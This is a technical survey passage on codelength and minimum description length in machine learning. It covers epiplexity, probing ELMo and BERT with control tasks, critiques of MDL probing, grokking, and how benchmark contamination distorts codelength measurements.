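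A larger comparison used Adaptive Data Optimization (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which shifts the mixture during training towards the kinds of text on which the loss is falling fastest. Language models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 125 billion tokens, did better with this method than with the standard mixture on a set of seven tasks and on two other text collections, and the loss-curve estimate of epiplexity was also higher. But choosing data on which the loss falls quickly tends to enlarge the area under the curve, so the method raises the estimate almost by design. One such comparison can't establish that the extra epiplexity caused the better results, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, not whether that structure is useful for a given task.

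### Structure for whom?

Epiplexity depends on the programming language and the time limit as well as the data. Without a time limit, the invariance theorem guarantees that changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. This guarantee fails under a fixed time limit because an interpreter adds running time as well as bits, so a program that just meets the limit in one language may miss it in another.

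Epiplexity also depends on the learner's prior knowledge. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of the same simulated price paths can drop sharply once the learner receives the simulator's code, because the learner no longer has to discover a description of them.

The order of the data also matters when computing power is limited. In Shannon's theory, x followed by y contains the same total information as y followed by x. But if y is computed from x by a one-way function that only rearranges the possible strings, the time-bounded entropies of the two orders differ by more than any fixed multiple of log n. A fast model that fits the easy direction, from x to y, cannot make predictions in both directions that are consistent with Bayes' theorem.

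More computing power never lengthens the best total message, but it can increase or decrease the share of that message that counts as structure rather than noise. In an experiment with 64 steps of rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that first wrote out every fourth row. At smaller budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter message, and their epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because they learned more of the moving patterns that the rule produces. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter message and epiplexity dropped sharply, most likely because they had found the short rule itself.

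High epiplexity can therefore mean that a learner lacks the computing power to use a much simpler explanation. Finzi and colleagues accept that this might be true even of natural data, because a simulation of basic physics could in principle describe the data more briefly. They expect that no physical observer could ever have enough computing power to run such a simulation.

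## What does a codelength reveal about a network's internal representations?

Labels may be much easier to learn from another network's activations than from raw data. Researchers use this to study a trained network. They freeze it, record its activations for each input, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from those activations alone.

Many early studies probed language models for parts of speech. ELMo, a language model from 2018, represents each word in a sentence with one vector per layer. The layer 0 vector depends only on the word, while the vectors at layers 1 and 2 also depend on the rest of the sentence. A probe receives one of these vectors and predicts the word's part of speech, such as noun or verb.

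### What a probe can memorize

Such probes are often more than 97% accurate, but the network may have contributed little beyond the identity of the word. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a probe can learn to match the vector for "walk" with the tag "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task assigns each distinct word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and labels every occurrence of the word with that tag. Because the tags are random, a probe has to memorize the tag for each word. The memorized tags also work on new sentences, because most of their words appear in the training text. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

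| Probe on layer 1 | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the widest one also learned most of the random tags. Dropout, the most common way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. Using fewer hidden units, training on fewer sentences or penalizing large weights improved it, but only at some settings. In a second task, predicting the word on which each word depends grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden units was slightly more accurate on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

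Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe read the real tags from layer 1 with 97.2% accuracy and from layer 2 with 96.6%, but its selectivity was 26.0 on layer 1 and 31.4 on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read a word's identity more easily from layer 1, which would explain why accuracy was slightly higher there.

### Sending labels to someone who has the representations

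Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluated probes by codelength instead of accuracy. The codelength is the number of bits needed to send the tags to someone who already has the network's vectors. A probe that eventually becomes accurate still gives a long code if it needs many bits to describe or many examples to train.

They computed both the prequential and the variational codelength. For the prequential code, they split the dataset into eleven blocks. The first block holds 0.1% of the labels, and each later block ends at about twice the cumulative share of the one before, up to 100%.

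The training text has 950,028 tags. The first block has about 950 of them and takes 5.2 kbits with the uniform code, and the last block has half of them. The code requires training ten probes, which together use about as many examples as one probe trained on the full dataset. The large network doesn't need retraining. Voita and Titov estimate how much of the total codelength describes the probe by subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the data. The difference is the prequential regret.

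The variational code replaces the probe's weights with distributions and uses a prior that encourages training to remove whole units. It therefore also shows how large a probe the task needs.

The prequential codelength leaves out some labels that Bob would need. The standard training procedure stops based on the loss on a separate development set, so Bob must have that set's 40,117 tags before the message begins. The omission applies equally to the real and the control tags, so it should matter little when comparing them.

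### Real and random tags in ELMo

The main experiment used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a type that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. The uniform code for the tags would take about 5,200 kbits. The table gives all codelengths in kbits.

| Layer | Tags | Accuracy | Prequential code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7% | 173 | 163 |
| 0 | Control | 96.3% | 302 | 267 |
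| 1 | Real | 97.5% | 96 | 85 |
| 1 | Control | 91.9% | 515 | 470 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3% | 115 | 103 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4% | 717 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random control tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags took more bits to encode. Voita and Titov describe the codes for the random tags as at least twice as long as those for the real tags. They are five to six times as long at layers 1 and 2, but at layer 0 only about 1.7 times as long with the prequential code and 1.6 times with the variational code.

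Accuracy and codelength measure different things, so they can disagree at layer 0 without either being wrong, although "Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" concludes that accuracy is wrong there and codelength is right. A control tag depends only on the word, which layer 0 identifies. A real tag can also depend on the sentence, since "love" may be a noun or a verb, and layer 0 contains nothing about the sentence. The higher accuracy on control tags therefore correctly reflects what layer 0 determines, while codelength also reflects how hard the tags are to learn.

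Much of that codelength comes from the tags themselves. If the training text had 40,000 different words and each random tag took 4 bits, any code would need at least 160 kbits for the table of tags, whatever the representation. Real tags can take fewer bits per word if words with the same tag have similar vectors.

Each word has the same control tag at every layer, so the randomness of the tags cannot explain why the prequential code grows from 302 kbits at layer 0 to 717 kbits at layer 2. The increase must come from the representations, probably because the identity of the word becomes harder to decode at higher layers. The length of a control code therefore depends on the network as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize.

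The variational code also pruned the probes. Their hidden layers started with 1,000 units each and kept between 33 and 75 for the real tags and between 137 and 481 for the control tags. At layer 1, pruning reduced the probe from 2.1 million weights to about 40,000 for the real tags and about 307,000 for the control tags. Hewitt and Liang had searched for a suitable probe size, but the pruning made that search unnecessary.

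The variational code was 6 to 15% shorter than the prequential code in every row. Blier and Ollivier had found the opposite for images, where the variational code was two to five times as long. Voita and Titov suspect that the variational method used for the images caused the difference. The learning problem was also easier here, since a small probe learned from ready-made features and 19 times as many labels as CIFAR-10 has.

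### How stable are the results?

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the probes were more accurate on the control tags than on the real tags. The two narrowest probes, with 50 units per layer, were more accurate on the real tags. The real tags had the shorter code with all ten probes.

The order of the codelengths was stable, but some of their values varied. The prequential code for the real tags at layer 0 stayed between 163 and 173 kbits, while the code for the control tags ranged from 275 to 438 kbits. The control code was therefore 1.7 to 2.7 times as long, and the ratio was largest for the narrowest probes, which have the least capacity to store a lookup table.

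Codelength also distinguished layers that accuracy could not. With one random seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2. Another seed reversed the order, with 97.38% for layer 1 and 97.48% for layer 2. The code for layer 1 was clearly shorter with all five seeds. The two layers probably support nearly the same final accuracy, but a probe on layer 1 reaches it more easily.

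### Trained and untrained networks

A second kind of control keeps the real labels and removes the network's training. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors at layer 0 but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. They probed both versions for seven properties, using a larger collection of text for parts of speech. The table gives the prequential codelengths, in kbits, for three of the properties.

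| Property | Layer 0 | Trained layer 1 | Untrained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 (91.3%) | 192 (97.8%) | 294 (95.7%) |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 (75.9%) | 570 (86.4%) | 1,081 (77.6%) |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 60 (89.9%) | 51 (92.9%) | 65 (90.7%) |

The trained layer has a shorter code and higher accuracy in each row, and its accuracy is higher for all seven properties, so the difference that codelength shows in this comparison is also visible in accuracy. The accuracy gap for parts of speech looks small because both figures are close to 100%, but the untrained layer makes about twice as many errors (4.3% against 2.2%), while its code is only 1.5 times as long.

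The two codes disagree in the last row. A probe on the untrained layer is slightly more accurate than one on layer 0, but its prequential code is longer, so it learns more slowly. The variational code is instead shorter for the untrained layer (54.5 kbits against 57.4 for layer 0). At layer 2, the variational code is also shorter for the untrained network than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kbits). The two codes agree on the large differences in these experiments but not on all the small ones, so a difference of a few percent is not enough to choose between two representations.

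### Would more labels change the ranking?

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that the best representation according to codelength can depend on how many labels the researcher happens to have. Their theoretical example uses a version of the odd-number rule, in which the label records whether a fixed but unknown selection of the input's bits contains an odd number of 1s. They compare two representations, a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong and the raw input.

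Suppose the input has 20 bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A probe that uses the copy needs 0.47 bits per label, however much data it receives. A probe on the raw input can treat each example as an equation and solve for the selection. It needs one bit for each example that adds a new equation and none for the others, so its codelength never exceeds 20 bits. The copy gives the shorter code up to about 43 labels, and the raw input does after that. With 1,000 labels, the codelength is 469 bits with the copy and 20 bits with the raw input. As with colour and shape in the experiments on simplicity bias, the simple but unreliable feature gives a shorter code only when there is little data.

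Whitney and colleagues found the same effect with real data. On MNIST, they compared raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the internal code of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. They also compared ELMo's layers on part-of-speech tagging. The numbers in brackets are codelengths relative to the shortest in each row.

| Task | Labels | Shortest | Second | Longest |
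|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60 | Autoencoder | CIFAR-10 network (1.31) | Pixels (1.57) |
| MNIST | 31,936 | CIFAR-10 network | Autoencoder (2.26) | Pixels (2.31) |
| Parts of speech | 461 | Layer 0 | Layer 1 (1.14) | Layer 2 (1.15) |
| Parts of speech | 474,838 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 (1.24) | Layer 0 (1.76) |

With few labels, no representation allowed good predictions, but the codelength still ranked them. Whitney and colleagues therefore ask researchers to decide first what counts as solving the task. One of their measures is SDL, with the chosen loss as its baseline. The other, called ε-sample complexity, is the smallest number of labels n for which the expected loss on new data is at most ε:

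min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }.

With ε set to 0.1, the CIFAR-10 network needed 3,395 MNIST labels. Raw pixels needed all 31,936, and the autoencoder did not reach the target even with that many. For parts of speech, layer 1 needed 237,967 labels, layer 2 needed 474,838, and layer 0 needed more than the experiment had. With only 60 or 461 labels, the measure gave only a lower limit for every representation, which means there were too few labels to decide between them.

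The choice of ε can also reverse a ranking. In the odd-number example, the imperfect copy reaches a loss of 0.5 bits almost at once but never reaches 0.4. The choice is still arbitrary, but the researcher now has to state it. Whitney and colleagues suggest taking ε from the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. They also acknowledge that their measures, like codelength, depend on the probe and its training, and that accuracy may be a sensible criterion if nobody will collect more labels.

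MDL is meant to depend on dataset size, since more data can justify a more complex explanation. The objection applies when someone reads the result as a fixed property of the representation. For ELMo, the two papers agree that layer 1 gives the shortest code when labels are plentiful.

### Should researchers limit the probe at all?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe must be simple. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between representations R and tags T:

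I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tags, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower limit on the mutual information between the tags and the representation. The probe with the lowest loss gives the most accurate estimate, whatever its size. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the tags or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn the task only from information in the representation.

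However, the same definition makes probing nearly pointless. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its tags, so no layer can contain more information about them than the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT, another language model from 2018, almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, in which case its vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as the text does. Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. Whitney and colleagues point out that an encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy plan it describes, even if nobody can decipher the message.

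Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Codelength is one candidate, because it includes the bits needed for learning as well as the final loss. A definition based on codelength would have to specify the probe, much as the definition of epiplexity specifies a time limit.

They also compared BERT with word vectors that ignore the sentence. BERT gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than word vectors, so the other six results for parts of speech must come from imperfect probes or limited data. The small gains suggest that parts of speech are a poor test of what a network has learned about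 sentences, since most words have the same tag wherever they appear.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes, rather than choosing one, and keeping those that no other probe beats on both. One representation is better than another if its probes are more accurate at every level of complexity. A two-part code selects one point on a similar curve, and this point moves towards more complex probes as the dataset grows. The curve shows the whole trade-off, but comparing curves by a single score requires choosing a maximum complexity.

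*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a separate objection to control tasks, questioning the assumption that success on them is due only to the probe. The paper tested a probe that prompts the language model, and it reached 74.48% accuracy on control tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had suggested it was the most selective. Results from ELMo support the paper's doubt, because the codelength for control tags more than doubled between layer 0 and layer 2 with the same type of probe and the same tags.

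*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) defends small probes with an argument similar to the counting argument for random labels. A small probe's weights can hold only a limited number of bits. For example, a probe with a capacity of 10,000 bits cannot fit 100,000 random binary labels with more than about 68% accuracy. The paper infers that training accuracy above this kind of limit on a large, complex task means the network already held information about the labels. But the calculation assumes the labels are random. If they follow a rule that takes 60 bits to describe, a small probe may be able to store the whole rule, in which case the network need only have preserved the inputs.

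### Later uses of the method

Some researchers use codelength to check that a network has lost information. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on tasks such as classifying sentiment while trying to remove information about gender, race or age from its representations. They trained a second network to predict the attribute from these representations, and trained BERT to make those predictions fail. Earlier work had shown that a new classifier can sometimes recover an attribute even when the second network cannot. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers, called probes, and reported codelengths as well as a standard accuracy score.

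The goal here is a longer code, and across eight datasets, encoding the attributes took considerably more bits than after ordinary fine-tuning. But a long code shows only that one kind of probe has difficulty learning the attribute. A much shorter description of the attribute may exist, as with the pseudorandom generator.

Two studies from 2025 report a ratio instead of a number of bits. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) measures how well models that inflect words represent features of speech sounds, and divides the length of the uniform code by the prequential codelength. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the inverse ratio, so a higher value means less compression. Both use codelength because probe accuracy can be misleading. The first notes that a probe can do well even on random labels, and the second that the results depend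 heavily on the probe's settings.

The ratio in the study of speech sounds is meant to make datasets of different sizes comparable, but it only partly corrects for size. In the earlier example, the network that learned the clean rule used 2,500 bits for 10,000 labels, a thirteenth of the uniform code's length. With 100,000 labels from the same source, it would still use 2,500 bits, and the ratio would rise from 13 to 133. A language with more data can therefore get a much better score from an equally good representation.

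*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the prequential code to Chronos, a time-series model, and trains the probe with replay streams. By its standard, a good probe's codelength for the control labels should be about equal to the uniform code's, or longer. That standard suits labels that are random for every example, but not control tasks that give every occurrence of a word the same random tag. ELMo's control codes were 7 to 17 times shorter than the uniform code, simply because words recur.

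*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses codelength to judge explanations of a model's answers. The researchers gave five language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as one that placed the headquarters of a Welsh football club in Ankara. Four methods then scored each passage's words by their importance for the answer. A probe had to predict from the five highest scores whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory.

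Sun and colleagues first measured the mutual information between the scores and the source of the answer. They added the prequential code because mutual information doesn't penalize complexity and tends to overfit. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, the scores from deleting one word at a time removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source in a typical case, while two widely used methods, based on gradients and attention, removed about 9%. The two measures showed similar trends, which makes overfitting a less likely explanation for these results.

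### Information that a network does not use

A short code shows that a probe can easily learn a property from a representation, but the network itself may never use that property. In the untrained version of ELMo, for example, the first layer gave a code for parts of speech that was 36% shorter than the code from word vectors alone, and a probe could predict the tags with 95.7% accuracy. Without training, the layer had not learned to use parts of speech. It only mixed each word's vector with those of nearby words, which was enough to help the probe.

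Trained language models can also contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) asked five models about features of optimization problems and trained probes to predict those features from the models' activations. The probes were sometimes more accurate than the models' answers, particularly for more complex features.

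A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which Nadaf tried to steer the output of three families of language models by changing their internal activations. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though a two-layer probe and two other decoding methods had failed to find the answer in the activations.

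To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change its activations and see how the output changes. Probes can help predict the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into runs in which it answers directly, and trains probes to predict which states lead to a correct answer. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control task therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.

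The study scores its probes by how often they rank a successful state above an unsuccessful one, where chance is 0.5. Selectivity, measured against the shuffled-label control, was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on, averaging 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes therefore relied on information in the states besides their position.

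## Which kinds of memorization does a codelength miss?

A code can be short even when the labels follow no rule. It can also be long when the learner ends up with a simple rule. The four examples below use 10,000 labels from ten equally common classes, which take 33,200 bits to send with the uniform code.

### A hundred inputs, ten thousand labels

Suppose there are only 100 possible inputs, each with a fixed label chosen at random, and Alice's 10,000 examples are random draws from them. Each input turns up about 100 times. As with the 1,000 concepts that illustrated EDL, only the first appearance of each input takes any bits, so the prequential code takes about 332 bits, or 1% of the uniform code. A two-part code that sends the table takes the same 332 bits. (If Bob doesn't know beforehand that repeats always agree, Laplace's rule adds 13 bits.)

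This saving is consistent with the counting argument, which assumed a separate random draw for every label. Here only 10¹⁰⁰ lists of labels are possible, so about 332 bits are enough to number them all.

In theory, Kolmogorov's split between structure and noise handles this case correctly. A short program can describe the set of all lists in which equal inputs have equal labels, and picking out Alice's list from that set takes 332 bits. The model part then contains only this rule, and the table counts as noise.

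Regret and EDL both include the table's 332 bits as learned information. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* lists redundant examples as one reason EDL per example might not approach zero in a very large dataset. Here it does fall toward zero, from 0.033 bits after 10,000 examples to 0.0033 after 100,000, just as it would for a rule that took 332 bits to learn.

We can detect the table by counting only the bits for new inputs. For comparison, suppose the labels followed a rule that the learner picked up from the first 30 different inputs.

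| Labels | All 10,000 examples | The 100 first appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Random table | 332 bits (1.0% of uniform) | 332 bits (100% of uniform) |
| Rule | 100 bits (0.3% of uniform) | 100 bits (30% of uniform) |

A hundred inputs are plenty for this check, since the chance of saving 232 bits on random labels is below 2⁻²³².

An ordinary test set would not reveal the problem because it repeats the same 100 inputs, just as words recur in the control tasks for probes. With real data, researchers also have to decide which inputs count as new. A photograph with one row of pixels cropped off is a different file, but a network that has stored the original will probably recognize it.

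### Copying the nearest label

Now suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the ten classes occupy ten equal stretches of that range, in an order Bob doesn't know. A nearest-neighbour learner stores every example and gives a new input the label of the closest stored one. After m examples, its predicted label switches an average of about 1/(2m) away from each true boundary. With nine boundaries, it is wrong about 4.5/m of the time. If its confidence matches this error rate, and we count the full 3.32 bits for each of the first 50 labels, the message takes about 450 bits.

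A second learner keeps only the smallest and largest input of each class, at most 20 examples, and also copies the label of the nearest stored input. All inputs between those two belong to the same class, so the discarded examples never affect a prediction. The two learners make identical predictions throughout, so any code based on predictions gives them exactly the same codelength, although one stores 10,000 examples and the other at most 20.

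The short code reflects a real regularity in the data, since nearby inputs share labels. Copying labels from nearby examples would fail on the odd-number rule, where strings that differ in a single bit have opposite labels. A codelength of 450 bits doesn't show that the learner replaced its examples with a rule.

Learners that keep their examples can also have the shorter code on real data. TabPFN is a transformer that reads the labelled rows of a table as context and predicts further rows without changing its weights. Chlon and Huang compared it on two tables with gradient-boosted decision trees trained on the same 128 rows. Their test favours the learner with the shorter code on new rows, and it favoured TabPFN on both tables in every run. But when the task was to predict air pressure around aircraft wing sections from 128 designs, the test favoured a trained network over a learner that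 kept the designs as context.

We can find out what a prediction depends on by deleting stored examples. If we delete every example of one class from the nearest-neighbour learner, it misclassifies every input in that class's stretch. Deleting the same number from the middle of other stretches changes none of its predictions. A learner that had learned a formula for the stretches would not need the stored examples.

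Chlon and Huang made this kind of comparison on a network that decides whether a point in space lies inside an object, given a sample of points from its surface. Removing the 300 points that showed a small detail of a chair lengthened the code for that detail by 17.66 bits per query, while removing 300 similar points from an unchanged part added 0.001 bits. After each deletion, they rebuilt the network's internal state from the remaining points, because hiding the deleted ones would have left traces of them in the rest.

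Those 300 points were the only evidence of the detail, so any learner would have needed them. Deleting examples can distinguish a rule from stored cases only if a rule could reconstruct the deleted examples from the others.

### A rule found late

Suppose a learner predicts at chance for the first 5,000 labels, then finds the rule and makes no more errors. The message takes 16,600 bits, even if the rule itself can be written in 100. The final loss is zero on both old and new examples, so regret, EDL and SDL are also 16,600 bits. Switching to the uniform code during the slow start, which helped on CIFAR-10, would not shorten the message, because chance predictions already give the same codelength as the uniform code.

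*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* measures simplicity by speed of learning. The rule is complex by that measure but simple by the length of its description. Both definitions are usable, but they differ here by a factor of 166.

The total prequential codelength, plus the length of a short training program, is still an upper limit on the complexity of the final model, because Bob can reconstruct the model from the message. The regret is the difference between two upper limits, so it need not be an upper limit itself. For example, a network could copy 10,000 random labels into weights that never affect its output. It would predict at chance before and after training, so its regret would be zero, but its weights would contain 33,200 bits about the labels. Yang and colleagues make a related point about their three networks with negative regret, noting that a negative number cannot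 be an upper limit on any description length.

A direct code for the final weights can correct both errors. Abudy and colleagues point out that a network could in principle store a whole corpus in the digits of one weight, and that a code that counts those digits would penalize it. If a weight ranges over a width λ and needs to be specified only to a precision δ, it can hold about log₂(λ/δ) bits. With a range of 1 and a precision of 0.1, that is 3.3 bits. Storing 33,200 bits in the same weight would require a precision of 2⁻³³²⁰⁰.

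In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used a direct code to follow networks that grok, meaning that they find a rule late and suddenly improve on new examples long after fitting their training data. The networks learned modular arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. At each point in training, the researchers simplified the weights as far as a set tolerance in the loss allowed, then compressed the result and measured its size. Their estimates were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression, which uses most of its bits to encode random detail left over from the starting weights and the training process.

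The networks' compressed size rose while they memorized their examples and fell as they began to generalize. This rise and fall occurred only in networks trained with a method that limits how much the weights can store, partly by adding noise to the weights. Networks without such limits stayed at a high complexity and never generalized. A prequential total could not show the fall, because every label adds to it.

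DeMoss and colleagues measured a simplified copy of each network. In their main plots, the copy's loss could differ from the original's by as much as 1, a generous allowance, but the rise and fall in complexity also appeared at other tolerances. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports similar drops in other estimates of complexity, also on modular arithmetic. It suggests that delayed generalization in transformers may be a long period of complex memorization, but presents this as a hypothesis, not a proof.

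In grokking, a network finds the rule only after many training steps, while the learner in the example finds it only after seeing many labels. Alice and Bob's choice of when to stop training connects the two delays. Suppose a network could find the rule from 1,000 labels after 100,000 steps. If they stop each round of training after 10,000 steps, the code will never benefit from the rule, and training longer on the same labels would shorten the message.

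The requential code describes a trained student network directly, but it may not help when a rule is discovered abruptly. If the teacher has just found the rule and the student is still guessing, each label from the teacher takes 3.32 bits. If the student also needs 5,000 labels, the total is again 16,600 bits. The code is much shorter only if the teacher can lead the student through intermediate stages. Its length also never falls, and *Requential Coding* leaves open whether forgotten information, such as a discarded lookup table, could be removed. The compressed weights are a better measure of what remains at the end of training. So is the learning coefficient that Urdshals and colleagues estimate, which also depends on the weights and not on how long training took to reach them.

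### Labels the network has already seen

Suppose Alice and Bob break the rule for pretrained networks by starting from one that has already trained on the labels and gives each true label a probability of 0.999. The message takes 14 bits, even if the labels are random, because Bob already has the other 33,000 or so bits in the network.

For language models this problem is called contamination, and it usually means that benchmark questions and answers were among the training texts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, produced it deliberately. They trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions. The test set has 5,000 problems and about 1.4 million tokens. For each number of copies, they fitted the loss on the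 solutions to the curve

loss = E + C₀ · C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation used in training and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. E was 3.594 without contamination and 0.0347 with 316 copies, which would make the code for the solutions about 100 times shorter. With a single copy, almost all models already had a loss below 3.594. By this estimate, no amount of training on the clean text could have matched them.

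The limit of 3.594 is an extrapolation from five small model sizes, with one training run for each size and number of copies. The highest numbers of copies are also extreme. If the copies count towards the 20 training tokens per weight that each model received, 316 copies make up about 65% of the smallest model's training data and 6% of the largest model's. A single copy makes up only 0.2% and 0.02%, so the result for one copy is more worrying.

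Codelength changed at lower levels of contamination than accuracy did. With up to 10 copies, the models solved hardly more problems than clean models, and accuracy jumped only at around 100 copies. A model can therefore have an improbably short code for a test set without being able to reproduce the answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems or changed their numbers. Accuracy fell to the level of the clean models at every dose and never exceeded 0.04% in the results they list, so the high scores came from memorized solutions. Because models this small solve almost nothing on their own, the check could not have detected a slight improvement in reasoning.

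### Does rewording restore a clean test?

The rewording check measured accuracy, but contamination may still be detectable in a model's probabilities when it is no longer detectable in its answers. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compares eight methods for detecting text from a model's training data, using five models with 2.7 to 20 billion weights. One of the methods is perplexity, which is the codelength per token in another form. On the shortest passages, paraphrasing reduced its average detection score from 11.6 to 9.6. The scores of six of the other seven methods also fell, but none fell to zero.

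*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses codelength to test whether a model has memorized a dataset. A model that has not seen the dataset should predict one example better after reading others from it, while a model that has memorized it should gain little. The contamination score is high when the extra examples don't help. In the language model OLMo 7B, the scores had almost settled after about 2% of training. The method clearly detected contamination between benchmarks and their rephrased versions in a model with 1.4 billion weights. Among unseen datasets, those most closely related to the training data scored highest, so a high score may reflect familiarity with a subject as well as memorized text.

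Contamination can raise or lower EDL. Suppose fine-tuning on 10,000 labels teaches a network nothing, and each label takes one bit to encode both before and after, so the correct EDL is zero. If the test set has leaked and its labels take only 0.05 bits each, EDL becomes 10,000 − 500 = 9,500 bits. If the fine-tuning labels have leaked instead, EDL becomes 500 − 10,000 = −9,500 bits.

A leaked test's codelength can rise even as the model gets better at solving problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on separate MATH training problems, the loss on the test solutions fell for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and rose for those that had seen more. On problems with altered numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The loss on the test solutions rose because the heavily contaminated models were forgetting them faster than they were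 learning to solve problems.

### Testing on new text

The most direct remedy is to measure codelength on text written after the model was trained. For *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) collected 7,000 newly published samples for July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and source code, and computed codelengths for 80 language models. They report each codelength as a percentage of the text's original size. Among the 25 models in their main table, the average across text types ranged from 6.00% for Gemma-4-31B to 9.88% for a model with half a billion weights.

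These codelengths don't include the models' weights. At 16 bits per weight, Gemma-4-31B takes up about 63 gigabytes. The samples contain at most 25 million tokens, which would be 250 megabytes even at 10 bytes per token, so a message that included the weights would be far longer than the text. Leaving out the weights is legitimate if they don't depend on the samples, which is why the publication date matters.

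A recent text can still contain passages from a model's training data, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. New articles can quote old ones, and new programs can contain code copied from older ones. Gemma-4-31B compressed new C++ code to 3.16% of its size and new English fiction to 9.17%. Code is more regular than fiction, but copied passages may also account for part of the difference, and the percentages alone don't show how much. The benchmark removes near-duplicates from its samples, but this cannot remove a passage whose only other copy is in the training data.

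### Which errors exaggerate structure?

The kinds of memorization a codelength misses depend on whether structure is measured by the saving over the uniform code or by the regret. The saving suggests how regular the labels are, and the regret suggests how much the network had to learn.

| Example | Saving (bits) | Regret (bits) | Regularity in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated inputs | 32,900 | 332 | Only that repeats agree |
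| Nearest neighbour | 32,750 | 450 | The order of ten stretches, 22 bits |
| Rule found late | 16,600 | 16,600 | A rule of 100 bits |
| Leaked random labels | 33,200 | at most 14 | None |

Repeated inputs and leaked labels make the labels look more regular than they are, while a pattern that the network discovers late in training makes them look less regular. Late discovery also makes the regret, which estimates the amount learned, far too high. Leaked labels make it far too low because the network learned them before the measurement began. The regret also misses labels stored in unused weights, and overconfidence early in training inflates it.

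Opposite errors can produce the same total codelength. Suppose a network is contaminated because it has already seen half of 10,000 random labels, scattered through the list, and it guesses the rest. Encoding the labels takes 16,600 bits, the same as for the learner that found a rule late. But the running totals differ, because halfway through the list the late learner has used all 16,600 bits, while the contaminated network has used about 8,300 and continues at the same rate.
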